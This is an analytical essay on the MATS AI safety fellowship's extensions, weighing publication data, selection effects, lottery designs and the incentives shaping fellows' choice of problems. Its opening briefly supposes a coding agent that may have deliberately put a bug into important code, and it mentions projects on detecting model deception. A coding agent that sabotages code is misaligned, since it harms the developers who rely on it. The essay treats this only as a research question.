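Some recent fellows have taken on difficult questions without waiting for an extension. In posts from the winter 2026 main phase, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues study how to find out why a model did something. One post begins with an imaginary coding agent that has put a bug in important code. Its developer would want to know whether the agent did so deliberately or by mistake, but couldn't tell from the bug alone. The fellow with the lie classifier has the same problem when she has to tell deception from confusion.

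Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh had also done a research sprint together under Nanda, so each had a partner and some practice when they started. The posts credit the cohort as a whole and don't mention an extension, so it is too early to say whether the two will use one to take their work further. Their experience is evidence that preparation before a main phase can help in some of the same ways as extra months after it.

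### One extension or several years?

| Project | Early question | Later question | Time and setting | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Has one model really forgotten Harry Potter? | Can training remove three kinds of unwanted behaviour? | About five months, one team | Widening |
| Persona explainability | None published | Do steering vectors work reliably? (probable match) | About six months | Second project |
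| Steering | Can we steer a network that solves mazes? | Can we keep a chatbot in character? | Three years, several groups | Widening |
| Sparse autoencoders | Can we make good ones for GPT-2 Small? | How can others use them, and which are any good? | Over a year, new organisation | Second project, then widening |
| AI Safety Camp | Not clear from Bushnaq's account | Part of Apollo's agenda | Several grants, new organisation | Unclear |

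Only the unlearning project clearly grew in scope during a single extension. The others needed more time than any extension then offered, and most needed new people even more. Bloom, for example, would have struggled to build Neuronpedia without Lin, no matter how long MATS funded him.

The unlearning team and Bloom both published a first result in February, with weeks of the main phase left. Unlike most fellows, neither began the extension with a half-written paper. Publishing something small and rough early may therefore help, even if it has a bug. But there may also be a selection effect, since people who can get a result out in a few weeks are probably better placed to attempt something ambitious afterwards.

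These projects are a biased sample. They are traceable because they led to well-known papers, an organisation or a grant with an unusually specific description, and such projects are more likely to have grown. Even the reported setbacks come from people who did well later, such as Lin with his game. Cadenza Labs is a rare case of a team describing its difficulties while still having them.

The bias is worst for the projects that matter most here. A fellow who spent four months on a much harder question and made no progress may have published nothing, which would make the project impossible to trace.

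## Do extended fellows publish more, and is the extension the reason?

Extended fellows publish more. In MATS data from May 2026 on four cohorts, 75% of fellows who did an extension had at least one publication, compared with 59% of those who stopped after the main phase. It is much less clear that the extension is the reason, because MATS decides who gets one and may pick people who would have published anyway. Still, unlike the histories of individual projects, these figures include fellows who published nothing.

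### The unsigned analysis

The figures come from *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of 31 short studies meant to help MATS choose its autumn 2026 fellows. The comparison of plan grades with mentor ratings comes from the same collection. Its front page is dated 10 May 2026 but has no author's name. The author had MATS's application records, mentor ratings and list of alumni publications, so they probably worked for MATS or had its permission. A remark that one data problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding assistant did some of the work.

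| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, extended | Median papers, main phase only / extended | Mean citations, main phase only / extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 1 / 1 | 41.7 / 45.9 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1 / 3 | 33.0 / 37.8 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 2 / 2 | 10.3 / 18.9 |
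| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 0 / 1 | 0.9 / 8.3 |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) | – | 23.9 / 21.7 |

Extended fellows had a higher publication rate in every cohort, by 10 to 32 percentage points. The average gap is about 20 points (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 31), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although only cohort 6's gap would be convincing by itself.

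The bottom row is misleading. It shows a gap of only 15 points, and it shows extended fellows with fewer citations on average, even though they had more in every cohort. The reason is that 42% of extended fellows come from cohort 8, compared with 18% of the others, and cohort 8 had had less than a year to publish and collect citations. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another part of the analysis, recent cohorts have lower publication rates largely because they have had less time. It is therefore better to compare fellows within a cohort.

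MATS's own figures match the table in two places. The table has 75 extended fellows from cohort 8, and MATS said in 2025 that 75 of that summer's 98 fellows were continuing. In the table, 76% of cohort 5's extended fellows had published, close to the 75% in MATS's retrospective on that extension, though MATS also counted blog posts and code.

But the cohort 5 data are incomplete. Of the 63 fellows who took part that winter, 36 went on to the extension and 27 stopped. The table includes 26 of the 27 who stopped but only 25 of the 36 who extended. If none of the 11 missing extended fellows published anything, the rate for extended fellows drops to 53% and the gap between the two groups disappears. If all 11 published, the rate rises to 83%. Some of the 11 may have returned to MATS later, in which case the analysis counts them under a later cohort.

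### What alumni reported

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. When the unsigned analysis breaks down the answers by cohort, the gap almost disappears.

| Cohort | Any publication, main phase only | Any publication, extended | Top conference paper, main phase only | Top conference paper, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 6 | 7 of 11 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 12 |
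| 7 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| 8 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 15 | 4 of 18 |
| All four | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 13 of 42 (31%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

In cohort 8, the extended fellows were slightly behind the others on publications, but they were at most a few weeks into their extensions when the survey went out, so the comparison can't show whether extensions work. It is more useful as a picture of the two groups beforehand, and it gives no sign that MATS had favoured fellows who had already published when choosing whom to extend. Even that evidence is weak, because one more publication among the extended fellows would have made the groups about level.

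Excluding cohort 8, 81% of extended fellows had published, compared with 74% of the others. This difference is consistent with a modest effect or none. The survey was also voluntary, and alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer. The analysis counts a blank answer as a "no", so it would miss publications by anyone who skipped the question.

Other columns in the same breakdown look wrong. One lists all 18 extended respondents from cohort 8 as working at a leading AI company when they had only just begun a MATS extension. The publication columns may be correct, but they come from the same survey and were processed the same way.

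### Who ends up in each group

The most obvious alternative explanation for the gap is that MATS gives extensions to the fellows who were already most likely to publish. An extension requires a mentor's endorsement, and by week ten a mentor knows whether the project has a result worth publishing. A fellow with a strong result and half a draft is more likely both to get the endorsement and to publish. This selection effect makes the gap larger than the extension's effect.

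The plan grades probably contribute little to the gap, since they barely correlate with later publication. But fellows already differ when they arrive. Models in the unsigned analysis used only application data to predict who would publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, they scored the one who published higher 72–78% of the time. That range is probably too high, because the models were tested on the same fellows used to build them. For cohorts 8 and 9, the best predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. If people with better records also get more extensions, part of the gap existed before the main phase began.

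The jobs fellows take can also affect the publication gap between extended fellows and those who stopped after the main phase. Thirteen of the 27 cohort 5 fellows who stopped then had never applied for an extension. Anyone who left for a government post, or for a company that keeps its research private, may have published nothing, which would widen the gap. A fellow who joined a university or a lab that publishes a lot may have overtaken the extended fellows, which would narrow it. Leaving an extension early for a job also narrows the gap, because a fellow who leaves after a month still counts as extended. MATS reports that nobody left the spring 2024 extension early, but it has since told fellows they may leave early for a full-time job.

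People who attend twice cause a smaller problem. The analysis counts each fellow once, under their latest cohort. Someone who stopped after the main phase of cohort 6, then returned for cohort 7 and got an extension, counts as an extended fellow in cohort 7, probably with any papers from their first time included. This would inflate the publication gap. An extended fellow who later returns for only a main phase would have the opposite effect, but that is probably rarer now that most fellows get extensions.

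### Two years later

Fellows in the same cohort have had the same number of months since the main phase, but extended fellows have had more time to work on their papers. A fellow who stops and takes a job may finish the paper on weekends and publish it a year later. If the extension only brings papers forward, the publication gap between the two groups should be large at first and then close, so an early count would overstate the extension's lasting effect. MATS as a whole does seem to help some fellows publish sooner. In its 2024 alumni survey, 10% of respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

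The older cohorts suggest that speed doesn't fully explain the gap. By May 2026, cohorts 5 and 6 had had about two years or more, and most people who were going to finish a paper on weekends would have done so by then. Their gaps were still 22 and 32 points, larger than those of the two newer cohorts.

Cohort 8's 15-point gap may instead be an underestimate. The cohort's extensions started around September 2025 and lasted at least six months. Fellows who took a full year were still working when the author collected the data, and others would have had papers under review.

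### A shrinking comparison group

As extensions become normal, the fellows without one become a smaller and less typical group. They made up about half of the fellows in the table in cohort 5, but only 22% in cohort 8.

The mix of fellows who stopped has probably changed too. In cohort 5, MATS had turned down only about half of them for an extension. At the roughly 80% acceptance rate MATS gives for recent cohorts, it would have turned down about 19 of the 23 cohort 8 fellows who didn't continue. The comparison group would then be mostly people whose work MATS judged weakest, which would inflate the gap more than in cohort 5.

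The 15-point gap in publication rates between extended fellows and the rest reflects a difference of only two or three people. Across MATS cohort 8, 57 of 96 fellows had published. If MATS had handed out extensions at random and they made no difference, we would expect about 44 or 45 of the 75 extended fellows to have published, and 47 had.

Together, these biases suggest that the effect of an extension on publishing is smaller than the 20-point average gap. I would be surprised if there were no effect, since so many fellows leave the main phase with an unfinished paper and then get months of paid time to work on it. But the data are compatible with anything from a slight effect to a large one.

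### Just above and just below the line

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might have entered the field anyway, so their later success may reflect whom MATS selected rather than what the programme did for them. The same argument applies to fellows who are keen to stay for another six months.

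Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off score with people just below it. Suppose MATS scored extension applicants out of 100 and accepted everyone with at least 70. Fellows who scored 90 and 50 probably differ in many ways, but those who scored 71 and 69 should be much alike, except that only the higher scorers got an extension. A sudden jump in publication rates at 70 would be good evidence that the extension causes fellows to publish more.

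This assumes that a difference of a point or two is weak evidence of a researcher's promise, which seems right. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A discontinuity design is better suited to studying admission to a fellowship, where programmes turn away most applicants, than to studying extensions. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in publication from 60% to 80%, and a discontinuity design needs more. MATS turned down perhaps 19 extension applicants in cohort 8, and not all of them were close calls. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data across programmes when cohorts are small, but this would add few people, because Pivotal, the other programme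 with a large extension, now turns down only two or three at a time.

MATS would also need to decide extensions by a single score, which it doesn't do now. If staff change a borderline decision because they know a fellow is about to submit a paper, the fellows just above and just below the cutoff are no longer alike.

### Drawing lots

A lottery among borderline applicants would avoid that problem. If 95 fellows applied for 75 places, MATS could accept the 60 strongest, turn down the 10 weakest and draw lots among the other 25 for the remaining 15 places. On average, the 15 winners and 10 losers would differ only in whether they got an extension. MATS ran three terms in 2026. At that rate, it would take almost three years to reach 80 losers, and their papers would take more time to appear.

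Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected to a similar proposal for admissions in the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit. He argued that the field has little time before very capable AI arrives and that worse fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who are volunteers and choose whom they work with. This is a serious objection to a lottery for the main phase, but a weaker one for the extension, because MATS could limit the draw to fellows whose mentors had already endorsed them.

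Fellows who lost the draw would still have a grievance, since they could be out of work within weeks. MATS could reduce the harm by drawing lots for the length of some extensions, so that everyone in the draw gets six months and half get twelve. This would test whether more time leads to more or different research, though not what the first six months do. The effect of more time is arguably the more useful question now that almost everyone who applies gets some kind of extension.

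A lottery also measures the effect only on borderline fellows. The strongest fellows might gain more from extra time because they have better ideas for using it, or less because they would have found a way to continue without an extension.

In the meantime, MATS could use the 76 to 106 mentor ratings it holds for each of cohorts 6 to 9 to compare extended fellows with others who had similar ratings and similar publication records when they applied. It could also check when each paper first appeared, since a paper finished before the extension began can't be a result of it. Neither check would remove the selection effect entirely, because a mentor may know things about a project that a rating doesn't capture, but if the gap shrank a lot, that would suggest that much of it isn't due to the extension.

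### More papers on the same question

If a lottery showed that extensions raise the share of fellows with a publication by 20 percentage points, that would be strong evidence for completion but almost none for widening.

The fellow with the lie classifier would count as a success once her paper on instructed lies appeared, and would get no further credit for moving on to learned deception.

The number of papers is not a much better measure. Extended fellows in cohort 6 had a median of three papers, compared with one for the others, the largest difference in the table. They may have taken on harder questions, but they may also have done second projects of the same size, or helped with other fellows' papers while sharing an office for several more months. The study of latent adversarial training, for example, had five contributors from MATS, so it could add one paper to each of five fellows'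 totals.

Mean citations depend heavily on a few popular papers. The 26 fellows in cohort 5 who stopped after the main phase had about 1,080 citations in total. If the tracker counts all of a paper's citations for each co-author, a single paper with 300 citations and three of these fellows as co-authors would account for 900 of them.

If MATS or its funders judged extensions by the share of fellows who publish, they could even discourage widening, because mentors would have a reason to endorse a fellow with a nearly finished paper over one with a harder question and nothing to show yet. To detect widening, MATS would have to ask outside researchers who don't know who won the lottery to compare each fellow's plan from the main phase with that fellow's latest work and judge whether the question had become harder or more general.

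## Can a later extension change the problem chosen at the start?

If mentors tend to endorse fellows who have a nearly finished paper, new fellows have a reason to pick a project that can become a paper quickly. They choose a project in the first week or two of the main phase, weeks before anyone decides who gets an extension, so the extension can affect their choice only through what they expect. For a longer project to make sense, they have to believe that they will probably get an extension and that the decision won't depend on having visible results by then. A fellow who doubts either should pick a project that fits into ten weeks, even if they later get six more months.

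*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) applied the economist Gustavo Manso's general theory of such choices to biomedical scientists. The theory predicts that people will explore untested approaches if their funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The funder has to commit to this in advance, because once someone has failed, ending their funding may well look sensible. MATS makes no such commitment. It reviews fellows partway through and turns down about a fifth of those who apply to continue.

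### A small project and a large one

Suppose the fellow who wants to catch AI models lying could start with either version of her question. The small project is the classifier for instructed lies. She has an 80% chance of completing it in the main phase, and success is worth 1. If she gets an extension, she does a follow-up worth 0.6 on average. The large project is learned deception. It produces nothing useful without an extension, but with one she has a 30% chance of a success worth 5. The numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

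If q is her chance of an extension, the average value of each choice is:

- Small project: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × q = 0.8 + 0.6q
- Large project: 0.3 × 5 × q = 1.5q

| Chance of an extension | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| 89% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 1.50 |

At an 80% chance of an extension, which is close to MATS's acceptance rate, the small project is slightly better. The large one is better only when the chance is above about 89%. A higher chance raises the value of both projects, but it raises the large one's more, because all of that project's value depends on the extension. So fellows could all choose small projects even if the programme extends most of them, but they would choose large ones if extensions were guaranteed.

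### When early results count

So far her chance of an extension has been the same whichever project she picks. Suppose instead that the small project's early results raise her chance to 90%, while the large project's lack of early results lowers it to 50%. The small project is now worth 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.34, and the large one is worth 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A programme's overall acceptance rate wouldn't reveal this problem. If three-quarters of fellows chose small projects and a quarter chose large ones, 80% of all fellows would get an extension, the same as before. Even slight favouritism towards small projects can also deter fellows from choosing large ones. If fellows with small projects were certain of an extension and those with large ones had a 90% chance, the small project would still be the better choice, at 1.40 compared with 1.35.

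MATS doesn't publish acceptance rates by type of project. It invites fellows to apply for an extension if they "demonstrate strong research potential" in the main phase, and a fellow could do that with a well-designed experiment that failed. But a newcomer choosing a project in week one doesn't know how reviewers will treat a failed experiment, and so may choose a project that is less likely to fail.

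Reviewers elsewhere seem to penalise risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, awards a standard grant called the R01, which researchers must renew every few years. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied more than 100,000 of these grants. It measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. On every measure, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators.

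Even new investigators usually run their own labs, so they are much further along in their careers than most fellows. NIH reviewers also judge a written application, whereas a MATS mentor has watched the project for weeks and may know that it failed for a good reason, so the penalty for fellows could be smaller. However, a mentor who wanted a publication could be less forgiving than an NIH panel.

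NIH also has a smaller grant, the R21, which researchers often use to prepare for an R01 application. In an essay for the think tank Brookings (2023), Stephan and Franzoni argue that this gives researchers a strong incentive to get their research "out-the-door" before they apply for the larger grant. A main phase followed by an extension creates much the same incentive. However, Stephan and Franzoni don't establish how many researchers would otherwise have chosen a harder problem.

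### How much depends on a guess

The fellow's decision also depends on how likely she thinks the large project is to succeed. The table below varies only that probability and again uses the assumption that early results don't affect her chance of an extension.

| Chance that the large project succeeds, if extended | Chance of an extension at which it becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 25% | Never |
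| 30% | 89% |
| 35% | 70% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 42% |

If she thinks the large project has a 40% chance, she should start it even without a guarantee, but at 25% a guarantee wouldn't be enough. Nobody can reliably tell those chances apart in the first week of a project, and a newcomer will find it harder than most. A guarantee therefore matters mainly to fellows who are already close to choosing the large project, and it is hard to know how many are.

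The problem with rewarding early results depends less on this guess. If the small project had a 90% chance of an extension and the large one had a 50% chance, the large project would need a better than 54% chance of success to be worth choosing. A programme that selects on early results would put fellows off nearly every project that is more likely to fail than succeed.

### Howard Hughes investigators

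Azoulay and colleagues have some of the best evidence that more forgiving funding leads to bolder research. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that usually appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction when an idea didn't work. Scientists who lost their appointment still got two more years of money while they looked for other funding. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project, and were harder to renew after a failure.

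The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. It gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. By this estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%.

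The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least successful earlier paper, after allowing for the year of publication. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, we would expect more hits but not more flops, so this is a good sign that the scientists were taking more risks. It isn't conclusive, because HHMI may have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks anyway.

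HHMI ended only 15.5% of appointments at the first review, so its renewal rate was about 85%, not far above MATS's 80%. In the made-up example, a rate of 85% would still favour the small project. But scientists who had published more, or had more highly cited papers, were no more likely to pass HHMI's first review, though they were more likely to pass the second. Only about 11 of 71 scientists lost their appointment at the first review, so a modest advantage there could have gone unnoticed. Still, HHMI's example suggests that a funder can encourage risk without renewing everyone, if it is patient about early output and softens the loss for those it doesn't renew.

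It is much less clear that MATS could get the same effect. The HHMI scientists had published about 33 papers on average before their appointment, and most were close to tenure, a permanent academic post. Besides more patience from their funder, they received more money, more prestige and detailed feedback from a panel of eminent scientists. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less exceptional researchers.

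Extensions may also be too short. For about three years, the HHMI scientists published no more than the comparison group, and they pulled ahead only after four or five. A MATS fellow with a twelve-month extension has less than 15 months in total. If bold research takes that long to pay off, fellows who choose a large problem will probably be looking for their next job before they have much to show for it.

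Some people take the risk anyway. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into that one, even though he believed NIH would cut off his funding if he failed. He had good evidence that the method worked by the time his grant came up for renewal in 1984, and he later shared a Nobel prize for it. Strict funding didn't stop him, but he had about four years to work before NIH reviewed his progress.

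### Would more time make people bolder?

HHMI changed several things at once, so its results can't show the effect of extra time alone. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate that effect by asking 4,175 US professors how they would use a hypothetical grant. They randomly varied its value from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included pursuing riskier projects, working faster and making ongoing projects larger.

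On average, a longer grant had no clear effect on whether professors chose riskier projects. But the effect of making the grant about 2.7 times as long was roughly 10 percentage points higher for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to zero, this implies an increase of about five points for tenured professors and a decrease of about five points for the others, though the decrease may just be noise.

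Myers and Tham's conclusion that longer grants encourage only tenured professors to take risks therefore seems fair, but they found the difference by searching for groups that responded differently, which makes it less reliable than a result they had set out to test. The effects are also small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% shifted the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

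The survey counts against the idea that guaranteeing extensions would lead fellows to choose larger problems. The professors could assume they would have the money for the full period, with no review in the middle. The untenured ones still showed no sign of becoming bolder, and fellows have even less security than they do.

Longer grants did make professors of both kinds less interested in speed. By the study's estimate, doubling a grant's length reduced the share who would use it to work faster by about four percentage points. A guaranteed extension might likewise let fellows slow down without leading them to pick a harder question. More money made professors more inclined to expand existing projects and less inclined to go in new directions, which seems closer to completing existing work than to widening the choice of problems.

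But a professor with a two-year grant already has time to try a fairly large problem, so ten years might not change what is possible. A fellow with ten weeks often doesn't have that time, and an extension could provide it. For example, a fellow might be willing to study learned deception but rule it out because the models would take three months to train. The survey shows little about people in that position, because it didn't include any grant shorter than two years.

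Myers and Tham's survey measured what professors said they would do, and nobody had to live with the consequences of choosing a risky project. Only about 3% of the professors they emailed completed it, though respondents resembled the other professors in their grants and publications.

### When the money stops

A fellow who doesn't get an extension loses an income as well as a project. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) examined a milder case, where NIH renewed a lab's grant but the money arrived more than 30 days late. It compared these labs with others whose renewals came through on time. Among the labs whose money was late, those with only one major grant spent 52% less than the comparison group over a 16-month period around the grant's expiry, and 96% less in the worst month. Those with several grants kept their total spending stable.

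Tham found no measurable change in publications but considers the estimates too imprecise to rule one out. Researchers may have used the funding gap to think and write, which costs little. A fellow without funding would probably do the same. Writing up an old result in the evenings is much easier than training new models, so a funding gap favours finishing the first paper over pursuing the harder question.

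Fellows have more in common with the junior staff in these labs than with the professors who run them. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked grant delays to tax and census records. In labs with a single R01, a delay made staff three percentage points (40%) more likely to no longer be working in the United States. About half of those affected appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were even larger for postdocs and graduate students.

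Technology companies pay well for similar skills, so many fellows have an alternative that a young biologist may lack. A fellow who takes such a job will still have an income, but the safety project will probably end.

Neither study looked at which problems people choose, but both show how much difference a second source of money makes. It also makes a difference in the made-up example. Suppose the fellow has an 80% chance of an extension and, if MATS turns her down, a 50% chance of continuing somewhere else, perhaps on a PhD or at her mentor's organisation. Her total chance of continuing rises to 90%, which makes the large project slightly better, at 1.35 to 1.34. A good backup plan can therefore partly substitute for a guaranteed extension.

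### Start small, then go large

In the example so far, a fellow who starts small spends the extension on a modest follow-up. She could instead complete the classifier in the main phase and begin studying learned deception in the extension. If the late start reduced her chance of success from 30% to 20%, the follow-up would be worth 1.0, and starting small would be worth 0.8 + 1.0q. That is more than the 1.5q from studying learned deception from the start, however likely the extension is. Starting small would still be better even if the late start cut her chance to 15%.

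She may not lose anything by starting late. Working on the classifier, she learns to run experiments and record a model's internal activity, and she can later test the classifier on the deceptive models. If that experience made up for the lost weeks, her chance would still be 30%, and she would also have the value of the first project.

MATS seems to have something like this in mind, since it expects fellows to become more independent as the programme goes on, and many probably need the practice. Near the end of the spring 2024 extension, most of the fellows who answered MATS's survey were uncertain about their career direction, including which research agendas were most promising. If people are still unsure about this after six months or so, they could easily have picked the wrong large problem in week one.

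Funders also have a reason to favor small first projects. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, argue that paying out grants in stages is an effective way to get people to use the money productively. A review after ten weeks lets MATS stop paying for projects that aren't making progress. But they also say more research is needed on how different stages of funding affect each other. This matters a great deal here because a review that helps MATS decide whom to fund may also affect what fellows attempt beforehand.

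*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, a study based on researchers' comments, found that most of those who discussed grant length thought short grants endangered good science. One humanities scholar compared the research they produce to "pre-fab houses, but no cathedrals". Only one researcher, a senior natural scientist in the Netherlands, saw a benefit, believing that having to release data and results made people work harder, which could eventually help long-term research.

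Starting with a small project works only if the fellow then moves on to the large problem, as the unlearning team did. Most fellows seem to spend much of the extension finishing the first paper instead, and for them the follow-up may be worth little more than the 0.6 in the original example. The case for a small first project is therefore strongest when the fellow can finish it in ten weeks, and weak when it takes eight months.

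### If the mentor picks the problem

At MATS, the mentor often chooses the problem or narrows the options, though the discussion above treats the choice as the fellow's. In one current stream, on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, the mentor proposes several projects by default and lets fellows suggest others. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch.

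When mentors choose the problem, their expectations matter more than the fellow's, which in some ways makes larger problems more feasible. An experienced mentor can judge better than a newcomer whether a project has a 25% or a 40% chance of success, and knows how previous fellows fared when they applied for extensions. Because the mentor's endorsement carries so much weight, a mentor can also tell a fellow in week one that a failed experiment won't count against them. This isn't a guarantee, but it removes much of the penalty for having no early results.

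A mentor can also spread the risk across several fellows' projects, which a fellow can't do. Someone with five fellows on five large projects, each with a 30% chance of success, has an 83% chance that at least one will work, provided all the fellows get extensions and the projects succeed or fail independently. Each fellow still has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing. From the fellow's point of view, mentors may therefore be too willing to assign risky problems. But many mentors want a paper from each project, which gives them a reason to avoid such problems.

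### What a success is worth to the fellow

A success on the large project might be worth five times as much to the field but less than that on a CV. If employers counted a success as two ordinary papers, the project's average value to the fellow's career would be at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The small project offers 0.8 even without an extension, so guaranteeing one wouldn't change her choice. With an extension certain, the large project would be the better career move only if employers valued a success at more than 4.6 ordinary papers.

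Myers gives a similar explanation for the survey results. He told Nature that for a professor whose contract comes up for renewal every year, the length of a grant matters less than "performing in the next year or two". Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who has studied science funding, suggested to the journal that changing one grant may not change scientists' overall incentives enough. On this view, even a guaranteed one-year extension would leave fellows looking for quick results, because they would still need a job afterwards.

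Fellows have good reason to worry about finding work. Three of the 18 fellows who answered MATS's follow-up survey were unemployed. Fellows noticed that leading AI companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience, and some felt they were taking large personal and professional risks to get into AI safety. Someone in that position may reasonably want a finished paper before anything else.

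However, employers also value independence, which a fellow can show through a serious attempt at a large problem even if it fails. The large project may therefore have some career value in the 70% of cases where it doesn't succeed. If a failed attempt were worth 0.5 to employers, the large project's value with a certain extension would rise by 0.35, from 0.6 to 0.95, still well below the small project's 1.40.

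The comparison is different for fellows who aren't about to enter the job market. About a fifth of those who answered the follow-up survey were doing a PhD. A fellow with a PhD place waiting will have several years of income and can keep working on the same problem, so she could reasonably start on learned deception in week one whatever MATS decides about her extension.

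## What does an extension cost, and what are the alternatives?

Fellows who have no PhD place waiting need someone to pay for the extra months, which are now expensive at MATS. For autumn 2026, MATS offers extension fellows a monthly stipend of $7,680 and up to $8,000 a month for computing.

| Stipend and computing for one fellow | Maximum cost |
|---|---|
| Ten-week main phase, autumn 2026 | About $30,000 |
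| Six-month extension | $94,080 |
| Twelve-month extension | $188,160 |

A six-month extension for 80 fellows, about the size of a recent extension cohort, would cost up to $7.5 million. The LTFF paid out less than that to all its grantees combined in the 11 months to March 2024.

Computing makes up just over half of the maximum. A policy researcher who runs no experiments would cost $46,080 for six months, so the real total for 80 fellows is probably well below $7.5 million. But these figures exclude housing, offices and staff. MATS advertised for two extension programme managers in 2026, at £75,000 to £130,000 a year each. Six months of both salaries would add roughly £900 to £1,600 per fellow. Research managers cost extra, but salaries would probably still be less than a tenth of the maximum.

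For winter 2027, MATS has raised the main-phase stipend and doubled the computing limit for technical streams, so a fellow in one of those streams could cost as much as $67,200 over twelve weeks. The extension stipend stays at $7,680, and MATS offers "continued compute support" without stating an amount. If the extension's computing limit also doubles, a six-month extension could cost $142,080.

### Money or mentors?

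One six-month extension costs about as much as three ten-week main phases, so new fellows look like the better value on money alone. But new fellows need mentors, and MATS concluded from its interviews with employers and funders that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, however much money is available.

Extensions take less of mentors' time. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week on each fellow in the main phase and half an hour in the extension (the half-hour is a guess). Three new fellows would take 60 hours of the mentor's time and do 30 weeks of work, some of it spent choosing projects and setting up. One extended fellow would take 13 hours and do 26 weeks of work on a project that is already running. If mentor time is scarcer than money, the extension is the better choice.

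It isn't clear that mentor time is scarcer. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept 80. There were plenty of willing mentors, but there may still have been a shortage of very good ones, because MATS selects mentors using expert opinion on the quality of their research directions.

The time an extra fellow takes also depends on how the mentor schedules meetings. Among the mentors MATS listed for summer 2026, Arthur Conmy meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week, so one more adds little scheduled time. Abram Demski meets each fellow one-on-one for an hour and also holds a two-hour group meeting.

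### Where the spring 2024 fellows went

Extensions also have drawbacks for fellows. Some fellows on extensions in spring 2024 had trouble with motivation and productivity, and some missed the collaborative energy of the main phase. They advised their successors to find collaborators early and not to isolate themselves "in pursuit of productivity". Collaborators matter especially for harder questions, which often need several people. The unlearning team had six core contributors, and a fellow working from home with only occasional calls from a mentor would struggle to put together a team like that.

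About five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 fellows who answered MATS's follow-up survey were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. The other three were unemployed, which MATS called a partial failure of its process for helping people move on. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in skills and experience.

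Six of the 18 were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants, and four were doing PhDs. Between one and three had joined established safety organisations (MATS gives two different figures).

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned this and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and at least one of the unemployed fellows had been aiming for a laboratory. One person got a technical job at a frontier laboratory, but not in safety.

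A longer extension might not have helped much with some of these jobs. MATS's interviewees distinguished research posts from jobs building safety measures into products. The product jobs require senior engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry and which a fellow wouldn't gain from six more months of research. Labs also often fill these jobs from their own staff.

Newer figures are more encouraging, but they don't separate people who had an extension from people who didn't. In May 2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By August, it was reporting 75% for those who finished before 2026. The figure may be lower only because the newest alumni had had less time to find jobs.

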